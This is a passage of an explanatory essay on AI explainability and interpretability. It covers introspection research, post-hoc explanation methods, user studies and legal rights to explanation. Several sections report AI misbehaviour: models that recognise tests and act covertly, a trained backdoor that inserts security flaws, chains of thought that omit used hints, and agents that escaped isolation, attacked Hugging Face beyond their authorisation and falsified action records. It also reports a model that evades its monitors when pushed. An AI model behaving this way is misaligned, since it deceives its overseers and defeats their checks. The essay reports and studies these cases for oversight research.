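No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had any effect. In another experiment, students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was well known, or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour by working out a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

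*Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) gives another interpretation of the stocking experiment. The shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and tended to prefer the latest one if it seemed no worse than the one before. Position would then have affected the order of the comparisons, and the shoppers could have truthfully said they were comparing quality. Even so, they didn't know that position affected their choices, and knowing this would have helped anyone else predict what they chose.

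In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at most 26% of the swaps, including those they only said afterwards they had suspected. Those who didn't notice usually explained a choice they had not made. One man said he had chosen a woman because he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

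The experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons that couldn't have produced their choice, but not that they never know their reasons. The faces were often similar, and nothing depended on the decision. When Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, they had an interviewer help some participants recall in detail how they had chosen. These participants noticed 80% of the swaps.

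### A double standard?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (Zerilli et al., 2019) concludes that people often demand more transparency from machines than from one another. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons, and we don't ask her to describe the brain activity behind it. Juries in the United States usually give no reasons for their verdicts. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should meet roughly the standard we set for people, with explanations like those people give in everyday life.

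In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making: For a Double Standard of Transparency*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue that machines should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in some situations, including automated transport. One reason to agree is that we have more background knowledge about people. A driving test of less than an hour is reasonable for people because examiners know from long experience that someone who stops for a pedestrian in the rain will also stop for one carrying an umbrella. The same test would be hopeless for an unknown machine. Changing a few pixels can make a neural network misread an image that looks the same to any human driver, so examiners can't assume that it will generalise as a person does.

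Replacing many people with one model also makes errors more uniform. If 100 loan officers each have a different prejudice, an applicant wrongly refused by one can try another. If all the banks use the same model, an applicant it wrongly refuses will be refused everywhere, even if the model makes fewer mistakes overall. People can also be punished for carelessness, which may make them more careful, whereas responsibility for a model's error falls on someone else.

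In other respects, machines are easier to study than people. Researchers can give a model the same loan application 1,000 times, changing only the applicant's name. A loan officer would remember the first application and soon guess what they were looking for. This is a reason to test machines more thoroughly than people, but it doesn't by itself justify demanding an explanation of how the machines work. The case for demanding one is strongest where tests can't cover the situations that matter and people have no long experience with similar systems.

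## When do tests and a model's own explanations mislead?

Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars met the legal limit in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the rules allowed. Repeating the laboratory test would have made inspectors more confident in the wrong conclusion. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

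The rule that n trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. But a language model's input may contain signs of a test, such as an email that reveals a secret at a suspiciously convenient moment, and these signs may affect its output. Without any intention to deceive, a model trained on articles about AI safety tests may produce the kind of answer that usually follows such a scene.

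### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, complicated a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. The researchers looked for early signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task. They found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

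The researchers then trained versions of two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions by one of them, o3, fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, according to a LessWrong post about the study. However, Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) warns that models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicates the results. In an experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also edited the written reasoning to make the model treat a situation as a test or as real, and the model acted covertly less often when it treated the situation as a test.

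We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose that a model recognises a share q of the tests, acts covertly at rate a in those tests and at rate u in the others. Then

$$\text{observed rate} = q\,a + (1-q)\,u$$

Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, but acts covertly 13% of the time otherwise. If it recognised 20.6% of the tests, the observed rate would fall to 10.3%. For the rate to fall to 0.4% without any real improvement, the model would have to recognise 97% of them. Test awareness at the measured level could therefore explain only a small part of a fall as large as o3's. But a model may recognise more tests than it mentions, and nobody can count the unmentioned ones by reading what it wrote.

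Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, said that the model remarked on being in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The problem was more serious with Claude Opus 4.6, according to its February 2026 card. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments.

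### Looking for what tests miss

Researchers who can read and change a model's activations don't have to rely on what it writes. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in Sonnet 4.5's activations that represented the idea of a test, and suppressed them. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, so the model's good behaviour in tests had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

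Barez and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which researchers deliberately trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training against examples meant to provoke the behaviour often taught the model to hide it better. A tester who used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have seen nothing wrong, and a real saboteur could choose a trigger much harder to guess than a year.

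A later team found that a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, could detect when the trigger was present. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the one with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time. It could raise an alarm when someone used a trigger, but it wouldn't help a tester guess an unknown one in advance. The team cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how the behaviour was trained into the model.

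Even an accurate probe can be hard to use when dangerous responses are rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is dangerous, and a probe catches 99% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million responses, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so a person checking the flagged responses would find about one dangerous one in every hundred.

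### The auditing game

The researchers with the probe knew what they were looking for, but in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a problem that nobody had described to them. They trained a language model on documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One of these flaws was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit the flaws, even at the user's expense, and not to admit it when asked.

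Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could inspect the weights and search the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, wrote prompts designed to expose the hidden objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which gave them leads about what the model was representing.

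This result doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, though people often cite it as evidence for looking inside models. The fourth team also lacked the training data, which included documents that described the invented flaws in plain English. Someone with a good search program and no interpretability tools might have found them. A fairer comparison would include one team with only the weights and another with only the data. Because only one team failed, the outcome may also reflect who was on that team.

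Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more systematic in *AuditBench*. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to the user. The models don't reveal the behaviour when asked about it directly. An AI agent then investigates each model with different sets of tools, so the researchers can measure how much each tool helps.

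The most effective tools used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model being audited. This method needs only query access, the kind of access the losing team had in the auditing game. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and training models more thoroughly not to confess made auditing harder. The model in the auditing game had learned from invented documents, so it may have been fairly easy to audit.

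Barez and colleagues report a similar result for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. So far, these oracles have not clearly helped AI agents that investigate models.

Varied prompts work well for finding a hidden behaviour that shows up in many situations, as loyalty to a country might in any conversation about politics. They are much less useful for finding a behaviour with one rare trigger, for the same reason that the ten-digit code was so hard to find. Internal tools should have their greatest advantage with rare triggers, but a benchmark can show this advantage only if some of its models have them. Researchers also put the problems in all these models on purpose, and nobody knows how closely those problems resemble ones that arise by accident.

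### Does understanding a model make it safer?

In their survey of interpretability, Barez and colleagues point out that many researchers assume that understanding leads to safety. They call this assumption "largely untested" and leave the question open. To test it, researchers would have to check whether an internal method detects deception or a dangerous ability, and whether simpler methods do so just as well. AuditBench compares internal methods with simpler ones, and the simpler ones did better.

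The survey also warns that partial understanding can make people too confident. If a team reports that it found no deception in the parts of a model it examined, a company may take that to mean the model isn't deceptive. Barez and colleagues want such reports to specify how much of the model the team examined and with which tools.

A published tool may also become less useful over time. If developers train models until a probe stops flagging them, the models may learn to represent the same information in a form the probe can't detect. Barez and colleagues compare this with evaluation awareness and fear an arms race between models and the tools used to inspect them.

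They still expect internal analysis to remain essential in the near term because it can reveal failures that behaviour doesn't. The examples of the sleeping trigger and the suppressed idea of a test support this view, but each was demonstrated on a particular model. The evidence better supports their more modest recommendation that developers use interpretability as one of several safeguards, not as a guarantee.

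### Asking the model

A simpler approach is to ask the model why it gave an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with the exact last digit. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which it had presumably learned to describe from similar text. Like the explanations of the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings, this was plausible but left out what had produced the answer.

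Many newer models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to be informative than an explanation written afterward, because the model uses it as input while producing the rest. If a model writes that 17 × 23 is 391 and then uses 391 in the next line, the written number affects the answer. But the text may leave out other things that affected the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer.

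Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They asked the question again with a hint that pointed to a different answer. In one version, the prompt claimed that a professor favoured that answer. In another, the prompt contained the answer along with a statement that someone had obtained it without permission.
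3. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. They corrected the results for answers that change by chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the hint was an answer that someone had obtained without permission, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

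The researchers also trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned full marks. The models learned to use this loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six kinds of task they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

The difference between 25% and 2% matters to someone who reads chains of thought in search of problems. If a model takes an improper shortcut ten times and has a 25% chance of mentioning it each time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention is

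$$1-(1-0.25)^{10} \approx 94\%$$

If a model mentions a shortcut in only 2% of the transcripts where it uses one, an auditor who reads ten of them has just an 18% chance of seeing it mentioned. An auditor who reads enough transcripts may therefore discover a habit that most of them leave out, but can't conclude from a single transcript that mentions no shortcut that the model didn't take one.

These experiments were an unusually hard test for the models, because a model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing a word about it. It is probably much harder to carry out a project lasting several days without writing down any of the plan. An incident in July 2026 gave investigators a large collection of written plans of this kind.

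### Reading the reasoning after an attack

OpenAI gave its agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied what the agents had written, with access to about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

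An outsider might have guessed that the agents were stealing the answers to their exercises. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and many agents gave more than one:

| Reason in the agent's chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that would score them, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
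| Obtaining shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out a task from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scoring program was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

The chains of thought also explained why the agents didn't hand in answers that would have earned full marks, even though they had found them within hours. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days trying to find out how the program worked. An observer who didn't know about this belief would have found their behavior baffling.

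The agents also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's computers). A few held back from particular steps on ethical grounds, and one refused to take part at all, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

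At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their actions, but they showed no such interest in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suspect that this is partly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. An experiment by OpenAI researchers supports this policy. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat, and it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. A chain of thought is more useful as evidence if developers don't reward or punish what it contains.

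The investigation had limits. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of actions. The false records that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed more skilful ones. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, reported differences between two sets of data that didn't exist, and was often biased towards the agent it was reading about. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have.

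The positive findings are therefore stronger. When an agent writes that its target is off limits, that is direct evidence, and people can check it against what the agent did next. GPT-5.6 Sol found almost no thoughts of alerting a person, but this is weaker evidence, because an agent might have had the thought without writing it down, or Sol might have missed it.

### A model that reveals less

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it was less monitorable than earlier models. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. The card calls the drop "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

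OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage unnoticed. These tests mostly show what Astra can do when told to, rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI also found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside text about something else, and infers that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit the experiments with hints.

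OpenAI also reports that Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Using real tasks probably makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. But if the flags depend on a monitor that reads the chain of thought, they could halve either because the model misbehaves less or because the monitor catches less of its misbehaviour. For example, if a model misbehaves in 100 tasks, the monitor raises 80 flags if it catches 80% of cases, but only 40 if it catches 40%. To tell which happened, OpenAI would need to count misbehaviour without relying on what the model writes, for instance by checking which files it changed.

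Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, helped write a 2025 paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

The design of future models could make the problem worse. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, so more of the computation can happen without any text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to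 lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable. OpenAI says it wants to preserve them, but also that its results show the need for ways of auditing models that don't depend on what they write.

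## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on an AI system?

If people can't count on a model to describe its own reasoning, they can use a separate program to explain its output. Researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation because the program works on an already trained model. Doctors and loan officers are supposed to use such explanations to judge when to follow or overrule a model. For this to work, the explanations must be true of the model and also improve people's decisions.

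### Explaining one refusal

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by income i and debts d, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank lends to anyone with at least 25 points:

$$f(i, d) = 100\,i\,(1-d)$$

An applicant with an income of 0.5 and debts of 0.6 gets 20 points, so the bank rejects the application. Suppose the bank's staff can run the model but can't see the formula.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates a model near a single case with a simple weighted sum. The program makes up similar applicants, runs the model on them and fits the sum to the results, giving the closest applicants the most weight. Four applicants whose income and debts are each 0.1 higher or lower than hers score 20, 12, 30 and 18, and the best fit is

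$$f \approx 20 + 40\,(i-0.5) - 50\,(d-0.6)$$

A small change in debts therefore affects this applicant's score slightly more than an equal change in income. The approximation gets worse for applicants less like this one. For someone with the highest income and no debts, it gives 70 points, but the model gives 100. When the input is text, LIME removes words instead of changing numbers, and the display usually highlights the words that made the most difference.

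The Shapley value, which an earlier section used to divide a network's score among its neurons, can also divide a prediction among its inputs. SHAP, a popular method from 2017, approximates it. Someone first has to choose a point of comparison, such as an average applicant with an income of 0.8, debts of 0.5 and a score of 40. If we replace the average income with our applicant's and then replace the debts, the score falls by 15 and then by 5. If we replace the debts first, it falls by 8 and then by 12. Averaging the two orders gives −13.5 for income and −6.5 for debts, which together account for the 20-point difference between the two applicants.

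Saliency maps are mostly used for images. They mark the pixels that matter most to the output, and the simplest kind measures how much the score S would change if each input x changed slightly:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

This is the gradient. For the refused applicant it is 40 for income and −50 for debts, the same as LIME's weights.

| Method | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| LIME or gradient | 40 | −50 |
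| Shapley value, compared with the average applicant | −13.5 | −6.5 |
| Shapley value, compared with a successful applicant (income 0.6, debts 0.2) | −6 | −22 |

All these numbers are correct, but a loan officer who saw only the second row would blame the applicant's income, and one who saw only the third would blame her debts. LIME and the gradient agree here because both measure the slope near her case. But Schuster and Boge warn that several methods can agree and all be wrong, and that researchers usually have no known correct explanation to compare them with.

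A correct Shapley value may also be useless for deciding what to do next. Suppose two models use savings as their only input, and they agree on an applicant's score and on the average applicant's score. Her savings then have the same Shapley value in both models, even if saving more would raise her score in one and lower it in the other. Someone who sees only the Shapley value can do no better than guess whether to save more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general version of this result for a class of methods that includes SHAP.

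It is also hard to rank a model's inputs by importance when they rise and fall together. If income and rent are closely related, a bank that retrains its model may get an equally accurate one that depends on rent instead of income. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be true of each model, stay the same after retraining and always place one input above the other.

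### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from output to input. If a map reflected what the network had learned, it should have changed drastically. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed this test. But the maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed, even when every weight was random.

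Those maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced similar pictures. With some other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible even though the positive and negative values in the map had been scrambled, so a viewer could easily have missed the change.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the labels but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

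Later researchers also questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, so its earlier failure depended partly on the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can use the weights and still fail. Some of the input's structure survives in a network with random weights, which can keep the maps similar.

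Researchers still use the test, but they now measure similarity more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one popular similarity score because it can stay misleadingly high. In *GeoXplain* (2026), maps for the weather model Aurora collapsed, as they should, once the whole network was randomised. By contrast, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that a new method ranked an image's pixels in almost exactly the same order after the network's last three layers were randomised.

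*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the test is easy to pass. A program that used the weights only to decide where to scatter dots over the image would pass, because new weights would move the dots, but its maps would explain nothing.

### Pricing flats with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether it helps people to see the model itself, which is a completely accurate explanation. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about a flat or eight, but everyone got essentially the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

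In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were clearly better at guessing what the model would predict. The test results imply that this accounted for about 13% of the variation between participants. But those who saw the formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact model as a black box. This mattered because, on ordinary flats, people would have done better by accepting the model's price.

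The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't, even though seeing it might have helped them notice the problem. The effect was small, accounting for under 1% of the variation, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

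Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the flat. In their third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again did worse, but with it there was no significant difference. The warning therefore helped people catch the mistake more than the formula did.

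### Explanations that persuade

The model was better than the participants at pricing flats. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative, and others answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test.

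On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time. When LIME also highlighted the most influential words, accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different. In the other two tasks, adding explanations also didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence. Replacing the automatic highlights with ones chosen by a person didn't help significantly.

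Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The averages don't show this because the AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would roughly cancel a loss of five points on the other eight. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's chosen answer did worse when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were an exception. The AI's mistakes there were mostly easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught people to be more careful.

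This also suggests why earlier studies found that explanations help. In one that Bansal and colleagues discuss, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time alone and about 75% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

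### Studies in which explanations did help

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). People given an AI's advice and an explanation did better than people with no help. But in comparisons involving 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people given the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

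A smaller experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), separated the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of its explanation. Participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and was 48.8% with the explanation, while their confidence increased. The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the one-point drop means little, but the results show no gain in accuracy from the explanation to match the increase in confidence.

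In an experiment reported in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), 4,302 people recruited online classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations did improve their performance. The explanations may have drawn people's attention to phrases they could check for themselves, or may simply have led people without medical training to follow a program that was better at the task. To tell these apart, researchers need to look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong.

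Feedback may matter too. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies to compare people working with an AI against either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people also learned the right answers, the pair did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range includes zero.

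That makes sense, since people who never find out when the AI was wrong can't learn what its explanations for wrong answers look like. But no study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Feedback also isn't always enough. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every question whether they had been right, and explanations still helped no more than showing the AI's stated confidence alone.

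An explanation is most useful when it makes the answer easy to check. If a program reports that 8,633 is not a prime number, anyone with a calculator can confirm this from the factors 89 × 97, but not from a list of the digits that influenced the program. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) studied people who received AI advice along with explanations and the underlying evidence. Those who felt they could rely on the AI tended to use its explanations slightly more, while use of the evidence was associated with lower reliance. The study can't show which caused which, because people who already doubt an AI may be the ones who check its evidence.

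### How often researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from about a decade. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and 128 of these, or 0.7% of all the papers, included one. (A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives the number as 126.) Suh had expected 30 or 40%.

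The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study". It would apparently have missed the experiment by Bansal and colleagues with 1,626 people, because their abstract mentions "user studies" and none of the search phrases. Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true share were ten times their figure, only 7% of the papers would have tested their methods on people.

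Their closer reading of the 253 papers doesn't depend on that estimate. Of the 237 that were on topic, 109 had no test with people, even though their titles or abstracts had suggested one. Some of the other papers used weak tests, such as asking participants whether they thought something was explainable. These tests are weak because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them decide. In Bansal and colleagues' test with beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw highlights chosen by a person rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. But the highlights didn't make people significantly more accurate.

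### The right to an explanation

An explanation can be valuable to the person a decision affects even if it doesn't improve the decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

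The Austrian judges asked the EU's highest court what the firm had to do. The court ruled on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22), and *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) summarises the ruling. A company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

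Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision, such as a bank assessing creditworthiness. People whom the decision seriously affects can ask whoever used the system what part it played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses of this kind, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). People may have to wait until then to make much use of Article 86.

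### Contesting a decision without the mechanism

Neither rule requires a company to explain what each neuron does, and the applicant who was refused a loan may not need to know. If the bank has recorded someone else's debts under her name, she can contest the decision once she knows which data the bank used. The bank can also tell her that she would have got the loan with debts of 0.5 instead of 0.6. Its staff can confirm this by running the model again with the lower figure, without seeing the formula.

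Statements like this are easier to defend in court than a LIME approximation. The Court requires a description of what the company actually did, and Rudin objected to post-hoc explanations because a simplified copy of a model must sometimes be inaccurate. But a bank can choose which true statement to make. An income of 0.625 would also have been enough, and an applicant who hears only about her debts may not realise that her income counted against her.

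If the applicant suspects that the model treats people of her nationality unfairly, she needs different evidence, because a true statement about her debts doesn't address that complaint. A regulator could run the model on thousands of pairs of applications that are identical except for nationality. If the scores differ, the regulator has grounds to act without knowing how the model produced them.

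If the scores don't differ, the bank may claim that the model never penalises anyone for their nationality. The tests support this claim only for applications like those the regulator tried, and the model could still use something closely related to nationality, such as an address. Anyone can see that the two-input formula uses only income and debts, though the regulator would still need data on real applicants to find out whether those are related to nationality. With a large neural network, the regulator would have to understand much of the mechanism to rule out a hidden penalty for any possible applicant.
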